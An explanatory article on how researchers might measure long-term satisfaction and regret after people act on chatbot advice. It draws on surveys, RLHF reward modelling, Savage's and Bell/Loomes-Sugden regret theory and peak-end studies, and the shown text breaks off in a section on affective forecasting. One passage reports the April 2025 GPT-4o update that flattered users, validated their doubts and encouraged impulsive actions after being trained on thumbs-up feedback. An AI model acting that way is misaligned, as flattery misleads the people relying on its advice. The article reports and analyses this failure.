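# Measuring Long-Term Satisfaction and Decision Regret After AI Advice

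## What is measured when AI advice is judged later

AI advice is a recommendation from an AI system to a person who then makes the decision. People ask chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude whether a symptom needs a doctor, whether to take a job, or how to deal with a debt or a problem with a partner. Developers and researchers mostly judge the answers right away, by asking the user or a paid rater how good the answer looks. But people want advice that will turn out well, and nobody knows how it will turn out when it is given. The alternative is to go back to the same people weeks, months or years later, find out what they did, and ask how satisfied they are with it or whether they regret it.

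Long-term satisfaction with AI advice is hard to measure, and the difficulties are only partly practical. A person's verdict on a decision can change several times as the results come in, and a question like "Are you happy with how it went?" can be about the chatbot, the choice or life in general.

### Who asks, and about what

More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and outside work they use it mostly for "asking", OpenAI's label for seeking information and clarification. Much of that is fact-finding. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives a narrower count, covering only conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do. Anthropic drew a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from different users, and used an automatic classifier to pick out the requests for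 guidance, excluding general questions of fact or opinion. About 38,000 conversations qualified, or 6% of those kept. Health and wellness made up 27% of these, career questions 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

The six per cent figure counts conversations, not people, so someone who asks Claude for guidance once a month and for spreadsheet formulas every day would probably not show up in it. Surveys come closer to measuring the number of people. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 49% of US adults used chatbots, 20% used them for medical advice and 10% for emotional support or advice. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) describes a survey four months later that listed eight health-related reasons for using a chatbot, and 34% of adults picked at least one. The longer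 list probably accounts for much of the difference between 20% and 34%. Fifteen per cent picked the reason closest to a decision, "to help decide whether to go to a doctor".

British figures show a similar pattern. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and found that 31% of those who used chatbots at least weekly turned to them for personal and emotional support, a category that included help with important decisions. Nearly 93% of their online panel had tried a chatbot, compared with 58% in an Ipsos study for the BBC that they cite, so the panel leans towards keen users. Between 63% and 70% trusted chatbots at least somewhat on subjects such as health and law, compared with 38% on personal relationships.

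Asking AI for advice may also make people more likely to ask it again. After a week of advice-seeking chats, participants in *Tailored to you* (2026) felt more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or a subject expert, by roughly 0.6 standard deviations in each case.

### The chain from advice to later judgement

In an invented case, Ruth has a permanent post in a hospital's finance department, and a start-up offers her a job with lower pay and some shares. She describes her situation to an AI assistant and asks whether she should leave. The assistant recommends that she take the offer because she has eight months of savings, has no dependants, and says she is bored.

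On the day, Ruth finds the answer clear and encouraging and clicks the thumbs-up. Three weeks later she has resigned and met her new colleagues, and she is pleased. A year later the start-up has run out of money and Ruth has been out of work for three months. She wishes she had stayed, and thinks the assistant should have told her to ask how much cash the company had. After five years she says that leaving was the best thing she ever did. She got her current job through a former colleague at the start-up and prefers it to anything the hospital could have offered, and the hospital has since closed its finance department and outsourced the work.

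A researcher who stopped at twelve months would record a failure, while one who stopped at three weeks or five years would record a success for the same advice. The outcomes could just as easily be reversed, with a good first year and a bad fifth.

Between the assistant's answer and any of these verdicts lies a chain: advice, decision, action, consequences, later judgement. It can break at every link.

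Ruth may ignore the advice, or she may have made up her mind before she asked. The best evidence on this link comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a UK AI Security Institute study in which 2,302 people talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for twenty minutes and were contacted again two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. In a control group that had talked about hobbies, 59.5% said the same. Perhaps the hobby chats produced plenty of small, easy suggestions, or perhaps people tend to say yes to such a question. The 16-point gap between the groups is a better guide to what the advice sessions added than the 75.6% figure alone.

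People can truthfully say they followed advice that made no difference to their decision. If Ruth would have resigned anyway, the assistant's recommendation agreed with her decision but did not cause it. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. In 22% of the guidance conversations, users mentioned also seeking support from family, friends, professionals or other digital sources, so Claude was at most one of several influences there.

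People also do not always act on their decisions. Ruth might decide to leave her job and never hand in her notice. In the British trial, people who had discussed careers reported following the advice less often (64.8%) than people who had discussed health (73.0%). Luettgau and colleagues do not establish why. One plausible reason is that a person can start a daily walk tomorrow, but changing jobs takes longer than three weeks.

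The consequences of a decision appear at different times. Ruth learns within a month whether she likes her colleagues, within a year or two whether the company can pay her, and perhaps only after a decade whether the shares were worth anything. Researchers who follow up have to choose a time horizon, meaning the point or period after the advice at which they judge its result, and they miss any consequences that appear later.

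Somebody then has to ask people how they judge the advice, and usually nobody does. Ruth closes the window, and the developer's transcript ends on the day of the advice. Anthropic has proposed using Anthropic Interviewer, its tool for conducting interviews, to follow up with people after they receive guidance from Claude. Follow-up of this kind has to contend with attrition, the loss of participants between the first measurement and a later one. The British trial kept about 95% of its participants, but only over three weeks. Over five years, people change addresses and lose interest, and those whose venture failed may be more or less willing to talk about it than those whose venture succeeded.

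Suppose all of this goes well, and Ruth reports at twelve months that she is out of work. The cause is still unclear. The start-up may have failed because of its product or because investors pulled back that year. We could attribute the outcome to her decision only if we knew how she would have fared at the hospital, and to the advice only if we knew what she would have done with different advice or none. These are separate counterfactuals, since leaving may have been a serious mistake that the assistant did nothing to cause.

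### Immediate ratings and what they train

Developers rely on the immediate rating, the user's judgement at the end of the conversation, before any consequence is known, because it takes almost no effort to collect. Each of Claude's responses has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and other services ask for a number of stars. In a pairwise comparison, the person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. This choice can be almost arbitrary. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, reproduces a pair of ChatGPT answers so alike in content that it is hard to choose between them.

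These ratings do more than score a finished model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. The method in its present form goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who used it to teach programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots. It has two parts. Developers first collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, a second program that gives every answer a number, r. For two answers A and B, the reward model predicts the chance that a person will prefer A:

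P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If both answers have the same reward, the predicted chance that a person chooses A is 50%. If A is ahead by one point, the chance is about 73%, and by two points, about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the numbers until the predicted chances match people's choices as closely as possible. In the second part, the main model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same two components for today's language models.

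In the 2017 experiments, raters compared video clips one to two seconds long and took three to five seconds over each pair. A clip's reward was the sum of the rewards of its moments, so nothing that happened after the clip ended could count. This hardly matters for a simulated robot learning a backflip, because the clip shows what the rater wants to see, but it matters a lot for Ruth's question. A rater can see whether the answer is clear and considerate and whether it overlooks something obvious, but not whether the start-up will survive. A reward model fitted to such choices therefore captures what makes advice look good to someone reading it, and training pushes the main model toward giving such advice, whether or not it turns out well.

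OpenAI ran into a version of this in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that was markedly more sycophantic, meaning more prone to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The new version validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional reward signal, which probably weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Thumbs data also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the new version did well on measures such as thumbs and side-by-side preferences in a trial with a small share of users, and OpenAI gave those results more weight. OpenAI called its explanation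 an early assessment, and the update included several other changes, so the episode doesn't clearly show what effect thumbs data have on their own.

One response is to find better judges. To reduce sycophancy in relationship guidance, Anthropic had Claude write two responses to each of a set of invented scenarios, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often on relationship questions, though Anthropic cannot say how much of the improvement came from this training. A careful grader can catch many faults without waiting for results. For example, it can immediately recognize one of Anthropic's examples of sycophancy, telling someone that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". But the grader judges the answer before anyone has acted on it, so it misses the same faults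 the user would, those that only show up later.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would in future give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. A few months later, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it said it was improving how it measured real-world usefulness over the long term. It also treats people's return to ChatGPT every day, week or month in that post as a sign that it is useful to them. Return visits are measured over time, but they are a poor substitute for a later rating, which is the user's judgement after some consequences are known. For example, Ruth may well come back every day in her second year because she is unemployed and needs help with applications.

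### Conversation, advice, decision, life

"Long-term user satisfaction" also leaves out what the user is satisfied with. There are at least four candidates.

A thumbs-up mostly captures whether the exchange was clear, pleasant and useful at the time. Asking later does not necessarily change what people are rating. Nearly all the Americans who use chatbots for health told Pew Research Center that the information was at least somewhat helpful, and some of them must have been thinking of conversations from months earlier. But they were rating the information, and Pew did not ask what they had done with it or how they were doing by then.

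A third party can judge the quality of advice separately from the quality of the conversation, without meeting the person who asked. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) had experts compare chatbot answers with the top-voted replies to people seeking advice on Reddit. The experts ranked the chatbots' answers higher overall and on effectiveness. Since they were judging text, "effectiveness" must mean how effective the advice seemed likely to be. Sometimes there is no recommendation to assess. OpenAI's stated policy since August 2025 is that ChatGPT should not answer a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" but should help the user think it through. Under that policy, Ruth would get questions and pros and cons, and a later judge could only assess whether these had helped her decide well.

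The decision was Ruth's. She knew things she never typed, and she may have left for reasons the assistant did not mention. Whether she decided well depends on what she could have known at the time, but people find it hard to keep to that standard once they have seen the result. The outcome is a separate question, and people can regret either how they decided or how things turned out.

The last measure is how the person's life went afterward, which researchers usually assess by asking about mood and well-being. People care about this most, but the advice affects it least. Ruth's fifth year depends on her health, her friends and the job market as well as on one conversation with a chatbot. If her well-being has not changed, the advice may have been useless, or it may have been good advice about a small part of her life.

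Ruth could judge each of the four differently. At twelve months she might say that the conversation was excellent, that the advice missed the one question that mattered, that leaving was still a reasonable bet for someone with her savings, and that the year was miserable. If the follow-up form has only one satisfaction box, she has to choose which of these to report, and readers won't know which she chose.

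## Two meanings of regret, calculated and felt

Calculated regret is the value of the best available option minus the value of the option chosen, in the circumstances that came about. Felt regret is the painful belief that one should have chosen or decided differently. A person can have either without the other. Ruth feels regret when the start-up has failed and she wishes she had stayed at the hospital. An accountant who had never met her could compare her income with what the hospital would have paid, and might call the difference her regret. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers mostly write about calculated regret, and psychologists and doctors about felt regret.

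### The value of the option not taken

The standard definition of calculated regret comes from the statistician Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, a book first published in 1954. A person has to pick an option a without knowing which circumstances s will hold. If u(a,s) is the value of that option in those circumstances, its regret is

R(a,s) = max over a′ of u(a′,s) − u(a,s)

The first term is the value of the best option in those circumstances, so the regret is zero if the person picked that option and positive otherwise. Savage called this quantity "loss". He thought the word "regret" was "charged with emotion" and wrongly suggested that the person always finds out about the loss, but later writers kept using it.

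Suppose the start-up job is worth 100 to Ruth if the firm succeeds, which has a probability of 0.6, and 20 if it fails. Staying at the hospital is worth 50 either way.

| | Firm succeeds (0.6) | Firm fails (0.4) | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of leaving | 100 | 20 | 68 |
| Value of staying | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Value of the better option | 100 | 50 | 80 |
| Regret of leaving | 0 | 30 | 12 |
| Regret of staying | 50 | 0 | 30 |

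The last column weights each result by its probability. Leaving is 18 points higher in expected value (68 against 50) and 18 points lower in expected regret (12 against 30). The gaps are equal because a person who always knew the future would get 80 on average, and the expected regret of any option is 80 minus its expected value. The option with the highest expected value therefore also has the lowest expected regret.

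If Ruth leaves and the firm fails, her calculated regret is 30, although she made the better choice on the odds she had. The same will happen to four in ten people who face these odds and choose correctly. If an assistant had told them to stay, their calculated regret in those cases would be zero, even though the advice was worse by 18 points on average. To judge advice by the regret that follows it, an evaluator would need either many similar cases or a way to remove luck from the score.

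An evaluator usually can't fill in the table anyway. Follow-up can show roughly what leaving was worth to Ruth, but the evaluator has to estimate what staying would have been worth. The list of options may also be incomplete, because a chat transcript contains only those that she or the assistant mentioned.

### Minimax regret

Savage considered people who cannot assign probabilities to the circumstances. Under the minimax regret rule, they find the greatest regret each option could bring and choose the option for which it is smallest. For Ruth, the greatest regret is 30 if she leaves and 50 if she stays, so she should leave. If she followed the more familiar cautious rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, she would stay at the hospital, because her worst outcome is 50 if she stays and 20 if she leaves.

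Savage rejected that kind of caution, using the example of a ladder that may be defective. Replacing the ladder loses 1 point, while using it loses 10 points if it is defective and gains 1 if it is sound. People who look only at the worst result will throw the ladder away however many tests suggest it is sound, because no other plan limits the loss to 1 point. If they look at regret instead, throwing away a sound ladder also counts as a mistake, with a regret of 2 points, so the test results can affect their choice.

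The rule has odd results of its own. Savage allowed people to choose at random, and if Ruth can do so, she should leave with a probability of five-eighths, which holds her average regret to 18.75 whether the firm succeeds or fails. Few people would want to make a career decision that way. Savage also admitted that the rule could go against common sense when people have some idea of the odds. Under the rule, someone in the 1950s who was offered an even bet that petrol engines would be obsolete in American cars by 1970 should toss a coin to decide whether to accept. If the start-up had only a 10% chance of success, leaving would be worth 28 to Ruth on average, and staying would be worth 50. But her greatest possible regret would still be 30 if she left and 50 if she stayed. Unless she could choose at random, she should still leave under the rule.

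The answer can also change when somebody adds an option that Ruth would not take. Suppose a competitor of the start-up offers her a job worth 90 if the start-up fails and nothing if it succeeds. If she joins the start-up and it fails, her regret is now 70, because she could have gone to the competitor. Her greatest possible regret is still 50 if she stays, and it is 100 if she joins the competitor. Under the rule, she should now stay, though nothing about the hospital or the start-up has changed. An evaluator who uses minimax regret needs no probabilities but has to know every option Ruth had and what each would have been worth.

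### Regret foreseen at the time of choice

Bell, and separately Loomes and Sugden, proposed in 1982 that people foresee the regret they may feel and allow for it when they choose. In a common form of their regret theory, a person compares options a and b by taking the difference in value in each circumstance, passing it through a function Q, and weighting the result by the probability p(s). The person chooses a if

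Σ p(s) × Q(u(a,s) − u(b,s)) > 0

If Q leaves the differences unchanged, the person maximises expected value. Regret matters if Q magnifies large differences more than small ones, for example by squaring them and keeping the sign. If the start-up has a 30% chance of success, leaving is worth 44 on average, and expected value favours staying. Compared with staying, leaving gains 50 with a probability of 0.3 and loses 30 with a probability of 0.7. Squared and weighted, the gain counts for 750 and the loss for 630, so Ruth leaves. She accepts a 70% chance of moderate regret to avoid a 30% chance of the greater regret of watching the firm succeed without her.

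People who choose like this can have preferences that form a cycle. For example, suppose three investments have different payoffs in three equally likely circumstances. The first pays 1, 2 and 3, the second 2, 3 and 1, and the third 3, 1 and 2. If regret grows with the square of the difference between payoffs, a person prefers the first investment to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Critics objected that a trader could charge such a person a little for each swap until the person's money ran out. Loomes and Sugden, in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, accepted that the theory allows cycles when people compare options in pairs, but showed that under a more general version the person would escape this "money pump".

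The theory has mixed support as a description of real choices. Connolly and Reb (2005), in *Regret in Cancer-Related Decisions*, write that a flaw in procedure undermined much of the early experimental evidence. Zeelenberg and Pieters (2007), in *A Theory of Regret Regulation 1.0*, agree that direct tests gave no clear support, but think later work has borne out the main assumptions that people feel regret about rejected options and try to avoid it in advance. Battigalli (2026), who extends the theory to games between several people, writes that economists have done little work on the subject.

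The best evidence for anticipated regret comes from experiments that vary what people expect to find out after choosing. In one that Zeelenberg and Pieters describe, people chose between a safe, dominant long-distance telephone company and a smaller, riskier one. They read that a local magazine would soon review one of the companies, and they leaned towards whichever one it was. They seem to have been protecting themselves from news about the option they turned down.

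This complicates follow-up studies. If Ruth expects never to hear of the start-up again, staying shields her from regret, and she may stay for that reason. Researchers who promise to tell her how the firm did may change her decision, and if they tell her without warning, they may cause the regret they want to measure. To apply regret theory to her choice, they would have to know how strongly she dreads regret and what she expected to learn, and the transcript is unlikely to include either.

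### Regret added up over many choices

In machine learning, regret usually means a running total. A bandit algorithm chooses again and again between options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines (the name comes from "one-armed bandit"). After n plays its cumulative regret, as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, define it, is

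R(n) = max over i of Σ x(i,t) − Σ x(c(t),t)

where x(i,t) is what machine i pays in round t, c(t) is the machine the player chose in that round, and both sums run over all n rounds. The player's total is set against that of the single machine that would have paid most.

There are two ways to average this over luck. Expected regret compares the player with the machine that happened to pay most, and pseudo-regret with the machine that pays most on average. A textbook, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), illustrates the difference with machines that all pay half the time. With two such machines and 100 plays, pseudo-regret is zero however one plays, because neither machine is better. But on average the luckier machine would have paid about 53 and the player gets 50, so expected regret is about 3.

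Ruth's decision is a game with a single round. If she leaves, her expected regret is 12 and her pseudo-regret is 0. If she stays, her expected regret is 30 and her pseudo-regret is 18. Pseudo-regret looks like the fairest score for an adviser, since recommending the worse option adds 18 points and bad luck adds none.

Calculating regret this way requires knowing what each option pays on average. A bandit algorithm learns this by playing repeatedly, though, as in real life, it never sees what the other options would have paid. In the standard setting, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that a good strategy can keep pseudo-regret growing only with the logarithm of the number of plays, so it makes mistakes less and less often. Ruth chooses only once, so she can't learn this way. A developer with millions of users could treat each conversation as a play, but the users are in different situations,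 and their payoffs may take years to arrive.

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi also point out that regret becomes ambiguous when the payoffs depend on the player's earlier choices. The formula uses the payoffs that occurred, but they might have been different if the player had chosen differently all along. If a popular assistant told every hospital accountant to leave, hospitals might raise their pay, and staying would then be worth more than it was when Ruth made her choice.

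### Regret as an emotion

Zeelenberg and Pieters describe regret as a self-blaming emotion that people feel when they realise or imagine that they would now be better off had they decided differently. To feel it, people must believe they had a part in the decision. In an example they borrow, the Tooth Fairy forgets a child's tooth, and the child feels disappointed while the parents feel regret. Felt regret also requires a comparison with something better, which can be imaginary, whereas calculated regret requires that the other option really was better.

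People who regret a choice behave differently from people who are only disappointed. In a study of customers let down by a service, Zeelenberg and Pieters found that regret predicted switching to another provider, while disappointment predicted complaining and telling other people. If users of AI advice are similar, a developer who counts complaints will miss many users who regret their choice and leave.

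A general question about happiness can miss regret. Zeelenberg and colleagues (1998) reused an experimental design in which a student ends up in a class either by choice or because a computer assigned it. Ratings of how happy the student would be did not depend on who had chosen. Regret was rated stronger when the student had chosen, while disappointment seemed weaker. Two people can therefore report the same satisfaction but differ in how much they blame themselves.

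"Regret regulation" is the idea that people try to limit their regret. They avoid decisions they might regret, and when they do regret one, they try to reverse it or to manage, deny or suppress the feeling. Zeelenberg and Pieters call this part of their theory conjectural. Roese, Summerville and Fessel (2007) add to it in *Regret and Behavior* but don't really disagree. If the idea is right, a low regret score after five years could mean that Ruth chose well or that she has come to accept a bad choice.

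Decision justification theory explains where the self-blame comes from. Connolly and Zeelenberg (2002), in *Regret in Decision Making*, divide regret into the comparison of the outcome with a better one and the feeling of having chosen badly. The second part is small if people can justify what they did. In one experiment that Connolly and Reb recount, participants judged how much regret a football coach would feel after losing a match. If the team had won its earlier matches, participants expected more regret from a coach who had changed the line-up, and if it had lost them, from a coach who had kept the line-up the same. The result was equally bad each time, but the coach's decision was easier to justify in some cases than in others.

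Connolly and Reb also separate regret by its target. Outcome regret is about what happened ("I regret that my cancer came back"), option regret is about the alternative chosen ("I regret having surgery"), and process regret is about how the person decided ("I regret rushing into it"). They argue that each has different causes and can occur without the others, and that researchers should often measure them separately. Ruth could be sorry that the firm failed, still think leaving was the right choice, and be angry with herself for not asking how much cash it had. The Decision Regret Scale, the five-item questionnaire most common in health research, would give her a single score.

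### Where the two come apart

Suppose Ruth had stayed at the hospital and the start-up had succeeded. Her calculated regret is 50, the largest in the table. But the firm was small and changed its name, so she never heard of it again and feels no regret. If a researcher asks whether she regrets her decision, she will truthfully say no, and an assistant that advised her to stay will get the best possible mark even though its advice led to the largest calculated regret.

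Feiler and Müller-Trede (2022), in *The One That Got Away*, found that people were more likely to feel regret when they did not see how the rejected option turned out than when they did. When people choose among many uncertain options, the one they nearly picked tends to be one they have overrated, and if nothing corrects that impression, they keep comparing their choice with an alternative that seems better than it is. Sanchez (2022), describing the same research in *New psychology research uncovers a “hidden source” of regret*, reports that people felt less regret about a candidate they had passed over once they had an accurate estimate of that person's ability.

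Another version of Ruth also stayed and heard nothing more about the start-up, but for years she has imagined that leaving would have made her rich. In fact the start-up collapsed within twelve months, so her calculated regret is zero. She knows as much about the start-up as the Ruth who feels no regret, so a researcher can't learn by questioning them, however carefully, which of them made the costly choice.

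Felt regret can also follow an outcome known to be good. Zeelenberg and Pieters, like Connolly and Reb, discuss Sugden's example of a man who drives home drunk from a party, arrives safely, and is horrified the next morning that he drove. He could not have had a better outcome, but he still has reason for process regret. Connolly and Reb doubt that many people are so self-critical, since good outcomes rarely make people look for mistakes. Zeelenberg and Pieters have some evidence to the contrary. In their studies, one of which followed voters through a national election, people who acted against their earlier intentions felt more regret regardless of the outcome.

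There are real cases of the opposite among patients, some of whom think another option would have been better but report no regret. In a study that Connolly and Reb cite, 34% of women who had breast reconstruction with silicone implants said they would be completely unlikely to choose the implants again, but only 16% reported regrets about the reconstruction. In another, eight of 19 cancer patients thought the drawbacks of knowing their genetic test result outweighed the benefits, but only one regretted taking the test. The others may have felt they made the right decision given what they knew, or they may have regretted it at first and got over it. Either way, asking people whether they would choose the same again measures something different from asking whether they regret their choice.

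### Regret after taking advice

People who receive advice can regret what they chose, that they asked for advice, or that they didn't follow it. It is fair to count any of these regrets against the adviser only if the advice affected what the person did and a better answer was possible with the information the adviser had or could have asked for.

Regret about the choice often fails the first part. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of any winnings to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither kind changed what they did with the money, so anyone who later regretted giving too little could hardly blame the chatbot. The British trial of GPT-4o suggests that advice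 sometimes affects what people do, but researchers need to establish that it did before they blame it for regret.

The coding instructions in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of chat records, count a user's regret only if the user links it to having acted on the AI's guidance. This rule excludes a good deal of irrelevant regret, but it will also miss users who were misled by the advice and blame only themselves.

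Neuroscience News' *Ignoring Your Better Judgment Increases Regret and Self-Blame* describes experiments by Woolley and Sah in which about 3,200 people chose between two lotteries, one with clearly better prizes. An adviser who knew no more than they did recommended the worse lottery to some of them. In most of the studies, those who followed this advice won ten cents. They felt more to blame than people who had chosen without advice, and did not put more of the blame on the adviser. The effect did not appear when the advice matched people's own judgement or when they rejected it. The advisers were human, but if the same holds for AI, the clearest failures of advice, in which it talks someone out of a better choice, will tend to appear in follow-up data as self-blame.

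The second part of the test is about quality. Selby, Aquina and Pawlik, in *When a Patient Regrets Having Undergone a Carefully and Jointly Considered Treatment*, discuss a patient who chose a mastectomy to avoid radiotherapy and later wished she had chosen the smaller operation. Her doctor might see this as a failure of their shared decision. Selby and colleagues advise the doctor to review how doctor and patient reached it, since regret is a risk whenever there are several reasonable options.

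At twelve months, Ruth complained that the assistant should have told her to ask about the company's cash, and the effect of that omission can be calculated. Suppose there was a two-thirds chance of a reassuring answer, which would put the chance of success at 80%, and a one-third chance of an alarming one, which would put it at 20%. These average to the original 60%. After a reassuring answer Ruth should leave, which is worth 84 on average, and after an alarming one she should stay, which is worth 50. Her expected value is about 72.7 with the question and 68 without it, so the omission lowered it by about 4.7 points. The omission was a mistake whether or not the firm survived, but her calculated regret after leaving would be 0 if it survived and 30 if it failed. Because that difference is much larger than 4.7 points, a real fault in the advice is hard to detect from results alone.

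How much people regret asking an AI depends partly on what they think of AI in general. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) had 245 people imagine being a new consultant who gets help with a report from either an AI tool or a senior analyst. In every version, the client is unhappy with the report. Those who imagined using the AI reported 0.89 points more regret on a five-point scale. The gap was 1.14 points where people at the firm usually asked an analyst and about 0.62 where they usually asked an AI. *Guidance Source Matters* (2025), a smaller experiment on choosing data for an analysis, found a similar difference. Median regret at relying on the guidance was 5.0 when it was labelled as coming from AI and 2.0 when it was labelled as coming from an expert or a group of analysts, though each condition had only 17 or 18 people.

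In the consulting story, the result was equally bad whoever had helped, so the extra regret can't be a measure of worse advice. Kornowicz and colleagues think the extra regret arises partly because people find it harder to shift blame to a machine than to a senior colleague. This seems slightly at odds with Woolley and Sah's finding that people don't shift blame to a human adviser either, but their participants had gone against their own judgement, and the imaginary consultant had none to go against. Regret at having asked should count against the assistant if the person would have decided better alone or with the help they would otherwise have sought. If the regret comes from having done something unusual at work, it will probably fade as using AI becomes normal, even if the advice stays the same.

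When someone ignores advice and later wishes they had followed it, their regret usually counts in the adviser's favour. Such cases may be common, because people seem to fear the opposite mistake, following bad advice, more. *The Role of Anticipated Regret in Advice Taking* (Tzini and Jain, 2017) found that people expected to feel worse about going wrong after following advice than after ignoring it, and the larger this difference, the less receptive they were to advice.

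Even so, such regret is not proof of good advice. If an assistant had told Ruth to stay, and she had left and the firm had failed, she would wish she had listened. But the advice was wrong by 18 points on the original odds and turned out well only by luck. An assistant can also give the right recommendation so unconvincingly that nobody acts on it. If researchers ask only "Do you regret your decision?" in a follow-up, they will record Ruth as a dissatisfied user of AI advice when she actually regrets not taking it. They can easily avoid this mistake by also asking what the assistant recommended and whether she did it.

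## What satisfaction means when people and their preferences change

Satisfaction is as ambiguous as regret. When Ruth says after five years that she is satisfied, she might mean that she has felt good from day to day, that she remembers the period fondly, or that her life as a whole is going well. These are called experienced, remembered and evaluative satisfaction. She might also mean that she is happy with her decision, that she got what she wanted when she asked for advice, or that she approves of the advice now that she knows the facts and has thought it over.

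These can rank two pieces of advice differently. Suppose one assistant tells Ruth to leave the hospital and another tells her to stay. Suppose she would follow either, and a researcher could somehow watch both lives for five years. If she leaves, she has an exciting start, a long and worrying spell out of work, and then a job she loves. If she stays, life is calm and rather dull until the hospital outsources her department, and she soon finds similar work elsewhere. She had told both assistants that she wanted to buy a flat within three years, which she could afford only if she stayed.

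| Meaning of satisfaction | What a researcher would have to collect | Better advice for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Experience from moment to moment | Frequent reports of how she feels, over the whole period | Stay |
| Remembered experience | One rating of the period, looking back | Leave |
| Evaluation of her life | A rating of her life as a whole | No difference |
| Satisfaction with the decision | A rating of the choice, separate from the chatbot and the job | Leave |
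| Fulfilment of her goals when asking | A record of those goals on the day, and facts to check them against | Stay |
| Endorsement on reflection | Her judgement once she knows the relevant facts, including how the advice influenced her | Leave, but ask about the company's cash first |

Staying gives her fewer bad days, but the bad days after leaving fade from her memory because things turn out well. She rates her life 7 out of 10 either way, since her health and friends are the same. On reflection, she approves of the gamble but not of the fact that the question was never asked, so she would endorse advice that neither assistant gave.

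### Experience and memory

The best-known evidence that experience and memory diverge is a cold-water experiment. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds and continued for another 30, during which the water warmed by about one degree and most students felt less pain, though it still hurt. The students expected a further trial, and when given the choice of which to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one.

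Nobody trying to minimise pain would choose the long trial, because it contained all the pain of the short one and more. The students' ratings during the trials help to explain their choice. Discomfort fell by at least two points on a 14-point scale for 21 students, and 17 of these chose the long trial. The other 11, who felt little or no relief, split almost evenly between the two trials. On average the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but this had little to do with their choice. When the researchers repeated the experiment without asking for continuous ratings, 24 of 37 participants chose the long trial.

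This pattern is called the peak-end rule. People judge a past episode roughly by the average of its most intense moment and its last, and its length matters little. In an earlier experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, participants saw series of discomfort ratings, supposedly made by someone else every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, even though its ratings have a higher total (19 against 15). The average of the worst and last ratings is 6 in the longer series and 8 in the shorter one. Across all the series, the peak and the end together accounted for 94% of the variation in judgements, and length for only another 3%.

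Something similar happens with patients. In the group's first study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, patients reported their discomfort every minute and rated the whole procedure at the end and again a month later. The procedures took between 4 and 69 minutes, but their length had no significant effect on either rating. *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003) followed this up with a randomised trial of 682 outpatients. For half of them, the doctor briefly left the tip of the instrument in place at the end, which prolonged the procedure but made its last moments milder. These patients ranked the colonoscopy 4.1 on average among eight unpleasant experiences, with eight as the worst, compared with 4.6 for the others. Over a median of 5.3 years, about half of all the patients came back for another colonoscopy, and the odds of returning were 1.41 times as high after the longer procedure.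 Together, these figures imply return rates of roughly 55% after the longer procedure and 46% after the standard one.

A career move is very different from a colonoscopy, and Kahneman and colleagues allowed that length can matter, as can moments other than the peak and the end. Still, if Ruth remembers her five years in a similar way, her answer depends heavily on the months just before the researcher calls. The timing of the question matters for this reason, and also because regret changes over time.

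Whether researchers should prefer experience to memory is partly a moral question. Kahneman and colleagues call the students' choice a mistake. But a patient who remembers less pain may be more willing to repeat a useful examination, and adding up the pain of each moment leaves out that benefit. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, considers whether a doctor should cause extra pain so that the patient will judge the whole episode less bad. Anyone who judged AI advice by remembered satisfaction alone would, by the same standard, have to accept the extra pain.

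### Mispredicted feelings and adaptation

People often make decisions by predicting how they will feel, and psychologists call this kind of prediction affective forecasting. According to Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), people are usually right about whether an event will make them feel good or bad, but overestimate how strong the feeling will be. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) write in *Affective forecasting* that people also overestimate how long the feeling will last. One cause is that they focus on the event and forget what else will be on their minds. Another is that they do not foresee how quickly they will make sense of the event and recover from it, especially when it is bad.

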